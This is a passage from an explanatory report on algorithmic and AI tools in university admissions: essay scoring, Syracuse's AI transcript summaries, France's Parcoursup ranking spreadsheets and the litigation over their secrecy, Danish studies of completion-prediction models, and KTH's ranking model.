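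The applicants wrote these essays, of about 150 words each, in 2008 and 2009. The University of Colorado Boulder, where some of the researchers worked, gives "Running track is so much more than a sport to me" as an example of a sentence showing intrinsic motivation. A chatbot can now write such sentences on request, whereas in 2009 a student had to think of them or get them from a parent or consultant. The study is good evidence that a model can find the same qualities in an essay that people do, but those qualities may now be weaker evidence of what the applicant is like.

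More recent tests cover newer language models, but mostly outside university admissions. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with a traditional scoring program. With carefully written instructions, the language models approached the traditional program's performance. Both departed from human scores for students still learning English. The traditional program had larger overall gaps, while the language models had subtler disparities that a university might miss if it checked only each group's average score.

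*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes a first use of a language model on real applications at Purdue University. The model helped evaluate about 1,200 statements of purpose from students applying to a summer research programme, and a coordinator reviewed its results. This setting is closer to degree admissions than a classroom essay test is, but the applicants were seeking a summer placement, and the paper reports work in progress. If a coordinator sees the model's rating before forming an opinion, their agreement with it can't validate the model. Validation would require someone to rate a sample of the statements without seeing the model's results.

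### Speed, cost and a second opinion

Universities defend essay scoring mainly as a way to make tired readers faster and more consistent. "Humans get tired; some days are better than others," Espinoza told Gecker, adding that the AI is consistent. Ava Butzu, a former admissions counsellor at the University of Michigan, told UNC's student newspaper that reading applications for 40 hours a week was sometimes "just like a drudge". Human readers can also be hasty. The former UNC student who inspected his file found comments full of abbreviations, such as "ppl" for people, and thought his reader had been in a hurry.

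Human readers are also expensive. Michigan hires 125 to 150 part-time readers to help with essays, at a cost of $500,000 a year, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. With over 115,000 applications, that is a little over $4 each. UNC budgeted at most $53,000 for automated scoring in 2024–25, or roughly 70 cents per application if it received about as many as the year before. The two universities were paying for different work, though. Blaire Moody Rideout, admissions director at Michigan's business school, said her team reads essays to learn about the applicants and doesn't grade their language. UNC still needed people for that kind of reading.

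Critics object that AI takes some of the humanity out of the process, and students see a double standard when a university that restricts chatbots in applications uses AI to judge them. Replacing the second reader with AI also loses some of the benefit of having two readers with different tastes, even if the AI is perfectly consistent. One person may give an unusual essay a 5 and another an 11, and under Virginia Tech's old system that gap would have sent it to a third reader. A model trained to match typical scores will tend to score such an essay near the middle. If the first reader gives it a 5 and the AI gives it a 6 or 7, no second person reads it. If the first reader loves it, the large gap between the scores brings in another person, who may not.

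### Syracuse's transcript summaries

In November 2026 Syracuse University announced that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts, starting with the current admissions cycle. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*, the AI will convert grades to a uniform scale, gather information about each applicant's high school and attach a short summary to the application. Admissions readers will also be able to ask it questions about the file. The university says that its staff will still review every application, and that only people will handle the final stages and make every decision.

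Syracuse expects faster decisions and more time for its counsellors to work directly with applicants. It has reason to want both because, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Syracuse can’t attract the students it needs to pay the bills*, it recently enrolled fewer students than it needed and was one of the slowest universities to reply to regular applicants last year. The transcript is also particularly important there because applicants don't have to send test scores. Syracuse University (2026) says this lets it focus more on academic success and challenging coursework.

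A summary can influence a reader even if it contains no score or recommendation. Suppose Tomas has a B average, with two Cs in his second year of high school and mostly As in his third, and has taken three of the four advanced courses his school offers. One summary might read, "B average, two Cs, three advanced courses." Another might read, "Grades rose to mostly As; took three of the four advanced courses available." Both are accurate, but a reader who starts with the first will probably look for an explanation of the Cs, while one who starts with the second has already been told that Tomas improved. In the engineering simulation by Bastedo and colleagues, adding facts about an applicant's school changed many officers' recommendations.

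Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A reader with the transcript open could catch a false statement in the summary that Tomas had failed mathematics. But if the summary leaves out that his school offers only four advanced courses, the reader would have to know the school already or search the file for something they had no reason to suspect was there.

Converting grades can change how applicants compare. One school may give a third of its pupils a 95 while another gives almost nobody more than 88. If the AI converts 95 to an A and 88 to a B, the second school's best pupil looks weaker than many pupils at the first. Information about the school could correct this impression if the summary includes it. The University of Pennsylvania also uses AI to help interpret grading scales consistently, and describes this use as "administrative rather than evaluative", with staff checking the results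 before they affect a file. For an applicant from a school with an unusual scale, administrative and evaluative uses are hard to separate.

A tool that answers questions gives the reader more control, but the answers still depend on what the reader asks. Asking whether Tomas challenged himself would bring up his advanced courses, while asking about weak grades would bring up the Cs. A reader who gets a quick, plausible answer also has less reason to open the transcript.

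A good summary could also correct a hurried reader's mistake. Stony Brook University in New York is testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out circumstances such as an illness or the death of a parent. Richard Beatty, an enrolment official there, told Gecker that this "allows the counselors to look at the transcript differently". These summaries are meant to influence the reader, and few people would object to one that draws attention to a bereavement behind a bad term. But the tool might mention one applicant's bereavement and leave out another's. ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* reports that North Carolina State University uses AI to summarise the main data from the application and transcript, and that a person then reads the essay and reviews the whole application. Officials from Michigan, Rice University and the University of Georgia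 said in autumn 2026 that they don't use AI to review applications.

Syracuse says it tested the process "carefully" on earlier applications after removing personal information, but it does not seem to have published an error rate, a comparison with staff summaries or the name of the software. Removing personal information protects past applicants' privacy, but if the live system receives details missing from the test files, such as names or home addresses, the test can't show whether the summaries vary with them.

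Checking the grades against the transcripts would catch conversion errors but not omissions from the summaries. To measure those, Syracuse could have experienced staff list the important facts in a few hundred files and count how many the AI leaves out, separately for well-known and unfamiliar schools. It could also adapt the design Lee and colleagues used for scores by preparing two equally accurate summaries of each file and randomly choosing which one a reader sees. If readers rated the same applicants differently depending on the summary, that would show that the wording affected their judgment.

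## France's Parcoursup and the ranking tools of its programmes

In France, almost every first-year programme recruits through one national platform, Parcoursup, which also offers programmes a common spreadsheet for ranking their applicants. The law requires a committee at each programme to examine the files. But France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, concluded in *Un premier bilan de l’accès à l’enseignement supérieur* (2020) that people intervene only marginally in programmes with thousands of applicants.

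### The central procedure

A March 2018 law created Parcoursup to replace APB, a platform that had used a lottery as a last resort to allocate places on oversubscribed degrees. About 980,000 people applied through Parcoursup in 2025, according to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a report by two members of the National Assembly (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026). In the main round, applicants can make up to ten unranked choices, some of which cover the same course at several institutions. Programmes cannot see an applicant's other choices. In 2026 applicants confirmed 14 million choices, counting each institution separately (Parcoursup, 2026).

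At each programme, a *commission d'examen des vœux*, a committee of some or all of its teachers, ranks the applicants. Selective programmes, such as the preparatory classes for engineering schools, can reject applicants. Non-selective programmes, which include most university degrees, can't, but if they have too few places, they rank their applicants and put those without a place on a waiting list.

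Once the committees have submitted their lists, the central software reorders them using three algorithms. One moves scholarship holders up until they make up a minimum share, another gives priority on non-selective degrees to applicants from the local education district, and a third allocates boarding places in preparatory classes. A fourth algorithm then sends out offers from the top of each list and passes back the applicants' answers.

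Applicants can accept an offer provisionally and keep waiting for a better one. In early June they rank the choices they are still waiting for. If a student then gets an offer from their second choice, the platform deletes everything they ranked below it, which shortens other people's wait, as a guide from Parcoursup (2026) explains. Programmes also overbook, because some people will decline. One with 100 places can make 120 offers on the first day.

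The ministry publishes the code of these central algorithms, and their effect on the committees' lists is fairly well documented. The Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master, the platform's official watchdog, estimates in its *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) that in 2025 the quotas got 17,000 scholarship holders into programmes that would otherwise probably not have made them an offer in the main round. Much less is known about what happens before a committee submits its list.

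### From marks to a provisional order

Committees can use the ministry's spreadsheet, build their own tool or rank applicants by hand. According to the Cour des comptes, 33% of programmes used the spreadsheet in 2019, but those programmes accounted for 66% of applicants.

For pupils at French schools, the school sends marks out of 20 and teachers' comments directly to the platform. The file also contains results from the baccalauréat exams that pupils take a year early, the type of baccalauréat, a form called the *fiche Avenir* on which the school assesses the pupil, and often a letter of motivation. The committee chooses which of these items count and how much. Members can also turn a written item into a number by giving it a mark themselves. In simplified form, applicant $i$'s score is

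$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k x_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k} + b_i$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the applicant's mark on item $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the committee has given that item, and $b_i$ is any automatic bonus, for example for pupils from a school with which the programme has an outreach partnership. The spreadsheet then sorts everyone by score.

The auditors found that one Paris law degree gave special weight to French and another to history and geography. In an invented example based on this case, two applicants, Sonia and Hugo, apply to both degrees. The first committee gives French a weight of 4 and the other three items a weight of 2 each. The second gives history and geography a weight of 4 and the other three items, including French, a weight of 2 each.

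| Applicant | French | History and geography | Mathematics | School's assessment | Score at first university | Score at second university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonia | 16 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Hugo | 13 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

Sonia ranks above Hugo at the first university and below him at the second. The school's assessment carries a fifth of the weight at both, but doesn't affect their order because they have the same mark for it. A published list of weights can therefore be misleading, because a subject with a high weight hardly affects a ranking if few applicants took it or if the applicants all did about equally well.

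The order is provisional, and the weights don't bind the committee. If Hugo reports in his file that he missed two months of school through illness, the first committee can move him above Sonia. Applicants can report such circumstances in a section of the form, but this helps only if someone reads the file. The head of the institution has formal authority over the final list.

The ministry's tool is a formula, and people choose its weights instead of training it on past data. Unlike GRADE or the Zucker model, it can't learn preferences from an earlier committee's decisions, though people can still build a prejudice into the weights. Courbon and Gumbs regret that the tool ignores the class average, so a 13 in a class that averages 10 counts for less than a 14 in a class that averages 15.

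### Evidence on how far committees change the order

The Cour des comptes had complete data on the 2019 session. Its analysts trained a statistical model to predict where each programme had ranked its applicants, using 56 pieces of information about each applicant, and then estimated how much each piece mattered. They published detailed results for four very popular programmes: two law degrees in Paris and two preparatory classes in mathematics, physics and engineering.

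| Estimated share of the ranking | Law 1 | Law 2 | Preparatory class 1 | Preparatory class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and school's assessment | 90% | 80% | 76% | 60% |
| Letter of motivation | 0% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Type of baccalauréat and similar | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Social and geographical criteria | 2% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| Identity, mainly the school attended | 2% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Precision of the estimate | 82 | 90 | 45 | 51 |

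The auditors concluded that the first law programme had almost certainly ranked its applicants automatically. At one of the preparatory classes, someone had evidently read the letters.

The auditors also examined the most oversubscribed tenth of large programmes at public institutions. On the median non-selective degree, marks and the school's assessment made up 83% of the ranking, and the applicant's letter counted for nothing. Only one of 191 such degrees, in sociology, gave the letter substantial weight. According to the auditors, committees deliberate when they set the weights, but afterwards they may discuss only a few files, such as those with missing marks, or none at all.

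The near-total absence of the letter from the results is strong evidence that hardly anyone was using it. The analysis used the rankings that committees submitted, after any changes by hand, so it should have shown an effect if committees had often moved applicants up because of their letters. The high weight on marks is weaker evidence of automation. The auditors counted marks as "easily automatable", but a teacher who studied every transcript and ignored everything else would produce the same result. Their method could also miss rare but important changes. If a committee read 3,000 files and moved 20 deserving applicants up by 500 places each, the estimated weights would barely change.

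The low precision for the preparatory classes fits the auditors' view that these programmes made more qualitative judgments, which are hard to predict with a formula. The low precision also makes the estimated weights for these classes less reliable.

The auditors also used as an indicator the number of applicants receiving automatic bonuses, which rose from 148,477 in 2017 to 462,015 in 2019. Part of that rise is probably due to the 2018 reform itself, which introduced ranking by marks for non-selective degrees.

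In discussing the committees, the auditors don't say how many ranks members changed by hand. A programme could easily count these changes by comparing the spreadsheet's order with the list the committee submitted. To find out whether anyone had read the files whose rank stayed the same, it would also need a record of which files people opened and for how long.

In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry says that the tool only calculates averages to help the committee, and that the decision belongs to the committee and then to the head of the institution. A Parcoursup guide (2026) tells applicants that teachers set the criteria and examine the files, and that the platform never does. These statements are accurate about who has legal responsibility and who chooses the weights. But a committee can spend hours debating whether French grades should count double without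 discussing any individual applicant.

The ethics committee wrote in 2020 that the law requires an individual examination of each file and forbids automatic ranking. The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, considered the system lawful on the assumption that no admissions committee fully automated its work. The Cour des comptes reports that a CNIL official told the Senate the authority could not be completely certain of this and had no means of checking every institution.

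### Large pools and small differences

In 2018 the lycée Montaigne in Bordeaux received 2,935 applications for 96 places in its scientific preparatory classes. Courbon and Gumbs calculate that reading them all, at ten minutes a file, would take one person 489 hours. Five teachers sharing the work would each need nearly three working weeks. In 2025 committees had from 1 April to 31 May at the latest to review applications, and their members also had classes to teach.

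Reading only the top 96 files wouldn't be enough. According to the ethics committee, at 98% of programmes fewer than half of the applicants would accept an offer. Offers therefore often go far down the list, to where applicants' scores are very close together.

Suppose the scores of 2,935 applicants follow a bell curve with an average of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Sonia's 14.2 would put her in about 380th place and Hugo's 13.8 in about 570th. One more mark in mathematics would raise Sonia's score by 0.2 and move her up about 75 places. To put Hugo level with Sonia, a member would have to move him past about 190 people, any of whom might also have been ill and most of whose files the member had probably not read. Leaving the order alone is quicker and easier to defend, even for a member who doubts that a 0.4-point difference is meaningful.

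Evidence from the Cour des comptes supports such doubts. It compared schools' marks with their pupils' baccalauréat results and found that one highly regarded Paris school marked 1.2 points more harshly than the average school, while another was slightly generous. Among schools with no pupils in the top baccalauréat grade band, some marked 1.8 points too generously and others a point too harshly. Differences this large could easily reverse the order of Sonia and Hugo.

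Some committees tried to correct for differences in marking by taking the applicant's school into account. The ministry's spreadsheet has no setting for this, but committees can add the school as a factor when they reprocess the data. According to the auditors, committees for up to 20% of the most oversubscribed non-selective degrees did so in 2019, although the ministry disputes that this happens. The president of one Paris university said it had adjusted some rankings so that applicants from schools with strict marking would not be disadvantaged. France's rights ombudsman warned that using the school to exclude applicants from less prestigious places could amount to discrimination. Courbon and Gumbs want to remove the school's name from the file. The ethics committee would first make marking more uniform, because without the school's name, a 14 from a strict school looks the same as a 14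 from a generous one.

The order matters less on a non-selective degree that eventually reaches the end of its waiting list, because everyone who is still interested gets a place and a low rank only delays their offer. Committees also have more reason to look beyond the formula for applicants who aren't coming straight from school, of whom there were 381,000 in 2025. The ethics committee points out that the marks, reports and decision tool that help committees rank school-leavers don't work well for these applicants.

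### The dispute over secrecy

The 2018 law kept the committees' deliberations confidential. Rejected applicants could ask for the criteria and the reasons for their rejection, but programmes didn't have to publish their ranking tools or even disclose that they had used them.

The students' union UNEF asked universities for their local algorithms. The Université des Antilles didn't reply, which counts as a refusal in French law, so UNEF took it to court and won in February 2019 (Tribunal administratif de Guadeloupe, 2019). In June the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, overturned the judgment and held that a university may refuse to give a students' union its rules for processing applications. It also noted that institutions had been required to publish their general criteria since March 2019 (AEF info, *une université peut ne pas communiquer à un tiers les règles*, 2019).

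UNEF then challenged the law itself in a case about the Université de La Réunion, from which it had requested the algorithmic procedures and their source code. The Conseil d'État (2020) referred the question to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. UNEF's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued that deliberation means discussing applicants and does not include setting up a formula, so a university could publish the formula without revealing what anyone had said about a candidate (AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020)).

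This argument is a problem for the ministry. If the members' real work is choosing the weights, then confidentiality protects the weights, but hardly anyone is examining individual files. If members do examine the files individually, publishing the weights reveals little of their reasoning.

The Cour des comptes agreed with UNEF on publication. It observed that the committees differ from exam juries, whose deliberations French law traditionally protects. A jury is sovereign and consists of teachers, whereas a Parcoursup committee proposes a provisional ranking to the head of the institution and sometimes includes administrative staff. The court also cited sports science departments across France, which had agreed on a common scoring system in 2018 and put it online, with the points for each subject, apparently without objection. In December 2019 the ministry still refused to require this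 of other programmes, on the grounds that people would think the tools alone made the decisions. The association of university presidents responded to the audit by affirming its confidence in the teaching staff (Conférence des présidents d’université's *Rapport de la Cour des comptes sur la loi ORE* (2020)).

On 3 April 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents but upheld the law, with a condition. After the application process, each institution must account for the criteria it used and state whether it used algorithmic processing (AFP, *Parcoursup : les établissements du supérieur doivent publier les critères de sélection*, 2020).

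Both UNEF and the ministry claimed the ruling as a victory. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced that universities would have to publish their algorithms once the national procedure was over. The press release from the ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, *Parcoursup : Le Conseil constitutionnel confirme la constitutionnalité du dispositif Parcoursup* (2020), welcomed the decision as validating the way committees examine files. UNEF's reading goes further than the condition AFP describes, because a report can list criteria without giving the weights or the code. In a later answer to parliament, published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry insisted that committees need not reveal all their documents, including any algorithmic processing. But the ruling gave the public, not just rejected applicants, a right to an account of the selection.

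### What programmes publish now

Applicants can now see each programme's general criteria on Parcoursup, a chart of how important each one is, and the marks of people who received offers in earlier years. A simulator estimates an applicant's chances from their type of baccalauréat, subjects and average. After the session, each programme has to publish a report on how it examined the applications.

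Of the programmes that took part in 2025, 73% had posted a report on the previous session. Of those without a report, 3% of the total were new, 12% were apprenticeship programmes that admit anyone who finds an employer, and 12% gave no explanation. The ethics committee wants penalties for programmes that don't comply. It also complains that selective programmes still don't disclose the simple rules by which they refuse people, such as a minimum mark, although the ministry explicitly asks for them. The committee has made recommendations on this for eight years. Its chair, Gilles Roussel, said in 2024 that many improvements were possible but that nobody was carrying them out, according to News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024).

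In its instructions for 2026, the Académie de Lille, a regional education authority, tells committees to record the precise criteria they used. The public reports should also list the school subjects that counted and explain why selective programmes left some applicants unranked.

Even a complete list of criteria may not show what a committee did with an individual file. The National Assembly's summary of the 2026 inquiry says that committees' ranking rules often go beyond the criteria on the platform (Assemblée nationale). AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026) reports that Courbon and Gumbs therefore propose that programmes state at which stage each criterion comes in. For example, a programme might truthfully list "motivation" but consider it only for the 200 applicants nearest the cut-off, so other applicants' letters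 could not affect the result.

### Letters and AI in the 2026 cycle

Applicants had to submit an application letter until 2024, and more than 70% of programmes still ask for one. In 2025 a pupil submitted a cookie recipe to test whether anyone read the letters, and got a university place. Many applicants now seem to write theirs with AI. Courbon and Gumbs recommend dropping the letter unless a programme specifically requires it and explains how it will be used. They also note, in favour of AI, that it can help pupils whose parents can't.

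Most heads of institutions who spoke to the inquiry still valued the letter to some degree, particularly for separating similar candidates. One engineering school says its committee "consults" every letter, but it does so with software that searches for keywords. Members then closely read the letters it picks out. This saves time, but a letter that describes building a radio without using the expected words may never be read by a person. A typical engineering letter written by a chatbot will probably include those words.

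## Denmark: grades, human assessors and a predictive model compared

Danish registers record how universities ranked their applicants and which students later finished their degrees. Researchers have used these records to compare three ways of choosing students: school grades, human assessors and a machine-learning model. The comparison is a simulation, and no Danish university or authority appears to have used such a model to admit students.

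### Quota 1 and Quota 2

About 85,000 people a year apply to Danish higher education through one national system, according to *Optag af studerende på universiteterne* (2026), a position paper from Danske Universiteter, the association of Danish universities. Applicants list up to eight programmes in order of preference and get at most one offer. About half of university programmes admitted every qualified applicant in 2025, but psychology programmes received 9,766 applications and admitted 902 people.

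A programme with more applicants than places divides its places between two quotas. Quota 1 ranks applicants by their average grade at the end of upper secondary school. For Quota 2, the institution ranks those who choose to apply through it, using criteria it must announce at least a year ahead. *The admission system in Denmark*, a guide from the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science, gives the deadlines as 15 March for Quota 2 and 5 July for people applying on Danish grades alone. The earlier date leaves time for assessment. *Understand the Quota 1 and Quota 2 application system* explains that Quota 2 applicants to the University of Copenhagen take a test, those with the best results have an interview, and the university then makes an overall assessment.

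Copenhagen is unusual in using interviews. Gandil and Leuven (2022), in *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, found that most programmes used work experience, particular school grades or written assignments in Quota 2, and few used tests or interviews. Some of these criteria need little judgment. In an answer published by the Danish parliament, the ministry defines an objective criterion as one whose factual basis and application are unambiguous. Universities may also use criteria that need more judgment, as long as those criteria are academic.

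An algorithm then matches applicants to places without predicting anything about them. It starts with each applicant's first choice. If a programme has too many applicants, the lowest-ranked move to their next choice, where they compete equally with the people already there. This continues until nobody moves. The algorithm applies Quota 1 before Quota 2 at each programme, so a poor Quota 2 assessment can't stop anyone from getting a place on grades.

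### Predicting who will finish

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*. They trained models on 376,802 students who entered higher education between 2006 and 2016 to predict whether a student would complete the programme that had admitted them. They tested the models on 47,404 students who entered in 2017, about 68% of whom completed that programme.

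The main models used only academic information: individual grades from lower and upper secondary school, the level of each course, the student's school specialisation, and the programme they entered. The researchers left out sex, family background and the identity of the school. They also had no access to the essays and CVs that Quota 2 assessors read.

The researchers compared logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees with two kinds of neural network that process a student's grades as a sequence of events. One was an LSTM, an older design, and the other was a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The logistic regression works much like a reweighted grade average. As described, it has no terms that combine grades with programmes, so a mathematics mark counts the same for an engineering degree as for a literature degree.

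Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.644 when given only the grade average and the programme. With the fuller academic record, it reached 0.685 and the transformer reached 0.696. These figures are well below the Zucker model's 0.93, but that model predicted what a committee would decide within months, while finishing a degree depends on much that happens after an 18-year-old applies.

Adding the assessors' Quota 2 rankings to the inputs raised the logistic regression's AUROC by only 0.003. But most students in the test had no such ranking, so even very informative rankings could not have raised the overall AUROC by much.

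### A simulated cut of one place in ten

Denmark had recently decided to reduce university intake by about 10%, so Nielsen and colleagues asked which students each method would have turned away. They removed roughly the lowest-ranked tenth of the 2017 entrants in each programme, first by the ranking used to admit them, then by each model's ranking. A good method removes students who would have dropped out anyway, so lower figures in this table are better.

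| Ranking used for the cut | Removed Quota 1 students who had in fact finished | Removed Quota 2 students who had in fact finished | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades or human assessors | 55.4% | 64.5% | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression | 45.6% | 58.0% | 47.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 45.2% | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| LSTM | 44.9% | 54.8% | 46.3% |
| Transformer | 42.2% | 54.8% | 43.9% |

The difference of 9.4 percentage points between the current rankings and logistic regression applies only to the students removed. The effect on a whole class can be illustrated with a programme that has 100 students, 68 of whom would finish, and must cut ten places.

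| Ranking used for the cut | Future graduates among the 10 removed | Graduates among the 90 who stay | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 6.8 | 61.2 | 68.0% |
| Grades or human assessors | 5.7 | 62.3 | 69.3% |
| Logistic regression | 4.7 | 63.3 | 70.3% |
| Transformer | 4.4 | 63.6 | 70.7% |

The simple model produces about one more graduate than the current rankings do. That roughly doubles the current rankings' gain over a lottery and adds up to 377 more graduates across the country. But nearly half of the applicants the model ranks in the bottom tenth would have finished.

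The models' advantage held for cuts of up to about 20%. Beyond that, the differences between the methods were less clear.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

Admitted students may be a poor guide to how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose 200 people with low grades apply to a programme, assessors admit 20 of them because of impressive work experience, and 15 of those 20 finish. A model that uses only grades would predict a 75% chance of finishing for all 200, although the 180 rejected applicants had no such experience and might have done much worse.

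Gandil and Leuven found signs of this effect in applications from 2010 to 2015. Among all students admitted on grades, moving up a tenth in the grade ranking was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in completion, compared with about 3.4 points among applicants close to the cut-off. Grades looked less useful among all admitted students because that group included people who would have got in through Quota 2 anyway and who tended to do well despite their grades.

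Nielsen and colleagues simulate removing students from a pool who had all entered a programme, so the registers show whether each one finished. This is a sound way to study a cut in student numbers, but it can't show what would happen if a programme used the model to replace some of its students with applicants it had rejected. The researchers say they can't extend their results to people who weren't admitted.

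The design may also favour the models. A programme with a cut-off of 10 has already used grades to exclude everyone below 10, so the remaining students' grades differ little, but it has not used the model's ranking to exclude anyone. Selection can also hide a correlation between rankings. Among all Quota 2 applicants in Gandil and Leuven's data, the grade ranking and the assessors' ranking had a correlation of 0.49, but among those admitted it was about zero, because applicants who were weak on one ranking got in only if they were strong on the other. The models' advantage over grades and assessors could therefore be smaller, or larger, in the full pool of applicants. This is less of a concern for programmes that admit everyone who qualifies.

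### What the human assessors contribute

In the 2017 data, students admitted through Quota 2 had lower school averages than those admitted through Quota 1 (5.8 against 7.6, on a scale that goes up to 12), but a larger share of them finished (74% against 67%). This may be because the assessors chose well, or because Quota 2 attracts more committed applicants.

Gandil and Leuven separated the two explanations by comparing applicants just above and just below each cut-off, who differ little except that only those above it get an offer. At the cut-off, people admitted through Quota 2 were about five percentage points more likely to complete the programme than people who had applied only through Quota 1. The whole difference came from who applied. Among people who had applied through both quotas, those admitted on grades did at least as well as those the assessors chose.

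Applicants who are keen on a programme are more likely to make the effort to prepare for a test or write an essay by March. Essays may also have helped assessors choose between applicants, although that result didn't hold up in a more flexible analysis. Interviews showed no benefit.

This finding weakens the case for the assessors' judgment, but it also complicates the case for replacing Quota 2 with a model. If a computer ranked everyone by their school record, applicants would no longer need to write the essay, and the programme would lose it as a sign of commitment. The simulation can't measure this loss because its students had applied under the existing rules.

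### Completion as a target

Unlike the targets of GRADE and the Zucker model, which were selectors' judgments of applicants, completion measures what students did. Danish universities also have a financial interest in it, because they receive about $21,000 to $46,000 for a bachelor's student who finishes on time. Danish students pay no tuition and usually get state support, so fewer of them have to leave for lack of money. In *Optimal admission to higher education*, Albæk (2016) had already derived an admission rule to maximise graduation rates when applicants come from different types of school.

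However, a student who leaves one programme and finishes another counts as a failure under this target. Gandil and Leuven found that about 50% of people admitted at the Quota 1 cut-off completed that programme, but about 80% completed some degree. An offer raised the chance of finishing any degree by 2.5 percentage points at this cut-off, compared with 6.8 points at the Quota 2 cut-off.

Choosing the applicant most likely to finish can therefore be a mistake even if society's only goal is more graduates. For example, Freja might have an 85% chance of finishing the programme and, if rejected, an 85% chance of finishing another. Emil's chances might be 65% and 40%. A completion model would rank Freja higher, but admitting her adds nothing to her chance of getting a degree, while admitting Emil adds 25 percentage points to his. To choose on this basis, the university would also have to predict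 each applicant's chance of getting a degree if rejected.

The same problem affects the study's estimate that using logistic regression would bring the government an extra $86 million per year group. Nielsen and colleagues multiply the 377 additional graduates by about $230,000 each in extra tax, which comes from comparing graduates with people who have no higher education. Many students who leave a programme or lose their place in it will earn a degree elsewhere, so the real gain is probably much smaller. A national cut would leave them fewer places to move to, so Gandil and Leuven's small effects are also an imperfect guide.

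A university may also have aims that completion doesn't measure, such as training researchers or giving people a second chance. Whether students finish depends on more than their abilities. If a programme teaches people from technical schools badly and many of them leave, a model trained on completion will give lower scores to the next applicants from those schools.

### Effects on different groups

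Nielsen and colleagues compared students by sex, immigrant background and parents' socioeconomic status. Their main measure starts from the ROC curve, which shows the share of eventual graduates a ranking accepts for each share of eventual dropouts it accepts. For two groups, $A$ and $B$, they calculate the area between the curves:

$$\int_0^1 \left| ROC_A(t) - ROC_B(t) \right| dt$$

where $t$ is the share of dropouts accepted. A value of zero means that the ranking separates graduates from dropouts equally well in both groups. Most of the models scored about the same as the current rankings, and the LSTM did somewhat better.

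This measure does not capture how many places each group gets. For example, four applicants from wealthier families might score 80, 70, 60 and 50, and four from poorer families 58, 48, 38 and 28. If the top two in each group would graduate and the bottom two would drop out, the ranking is perfect within both groups, so the measure is zero. But a programme that gave its four places to the highest scorers would admit three of the wealthier applicants, including one who would drop out, and reject a poorer applicant who would have graduated.

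Other tests in the study suggest that this is a real concern. Average scores and error rates differed between nearly all the groups, generally to the disadvantage of immigrants, poorer students and men, although students with similar scores finished at similar rates whatever their group. The paper doesn't report how the simulated cut would have changed the make-up of the student body.

### Performance and human oversight

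The trade-off in the paper's title has two parts, the first of which is between accuracy and explanation. Anyone can inspect the weights in a logistic regression, whereas methods for explaining a transformer's predictions can be inconsistent or misleading. The researchers calculate that choosing the simpler model would mean 136 fewer graduates a year.

The second part concerns people who overrule the model, which matters because EU law requires human oversight of such systems. Nielsen and colleagues had no data on Danish assessors doing this, so their study doesn't show what assessors would do if they saw the model's ranking beside an application. They borrowed a figure of 18% from a study of bail judges, and assumed that every override would put the decision back to the quality of the current rankings. On those assumptions, oversight costs

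$$377 \times 0.18 \times \$230{,}000 \approx \$15.6 \text{ million}$$

a year, or about 68 graduates. The researchers call this very uncertain. The assumption also excludes the main reason for having oversight, which is that an assessor might notice something the model has missed, such as a year of poor grades during an illness. If assessors overruled the model mainly in such cases, oversight would produce more graduates. If they mostly moved up people who interviewed well, it might cost more than the estimate.

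Quota 1, which admitted 81% of the students in the test, has no assessors. A model there would replace a grade average that applicants can check for themselves. Danske Universiteter wants to keep grades as the main way of sorting applicants because they are transparent, inexpensive to use and helpful in predicting completion. It would also like Quota 2 to grow slightly, partly to leave room for experiments with admission methods.

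### A performance model in use in Sweden

KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has gone further than the Danish universities. It gets about 16,000 applications a year for its master's programmes, and only about a tenth of the applicants enrol. According to KTH's project description, *DDMV1*, the university built a statistical model from the backgrounds and results of its former students. The model predicts how well an applicant will perform at KTH, calculates the uncertainty of the prediction, and helps to produce a preliminary ranking. The directors of 27 programmes used the model to support their decisions in 2024, and *DDMV2* reports that an improved version covered 29 programmes in 2025.

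According to *Student assessment of a questionnaire used during external master admission*, a poster by the project's leader, Andersson, assessing an applicant now takes two to five minutes, down from 10 to 20. Much of the time saved probably comes from a web form that collects the applicant's details in one place, so directors no longer have to open each document. But the shorter assessments leave directors little time to look for reasons to disagree with the ranking. Two directors reported spending three minutes on each application, and their school's goal for the following year was two.

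Some directors doubted the model. KTH's *Data-driven assessment of qualifications to master's programmes* acknowledges that there was too little data on universities in some regions and that the directors' concerns about this were justified. The model can only learn from students who came to KTH, so if only three have enrolled from a particular university and one failed, the forecast for the next applicant from there is based on very little data. A director who knows that university could correct the forecast. KTH does not appear to have published how often directors change the preliminary ranking or whether their changes improve it.

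## When European and US law treats a score as a decision

KTH describes its model as support for programme directors' decisions, and most universities that use scores describe them similarly. That description does not determine a university's legal position. In the European Union, data-protection law can treat a score as the decision if people rely on it heavily enough, and the AI Act regulates admissions systems even if a person makes the final decision. In the United States, the main federal question is whether race affected the outcome, though some states have begun to regulate automated decisions directly.

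### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

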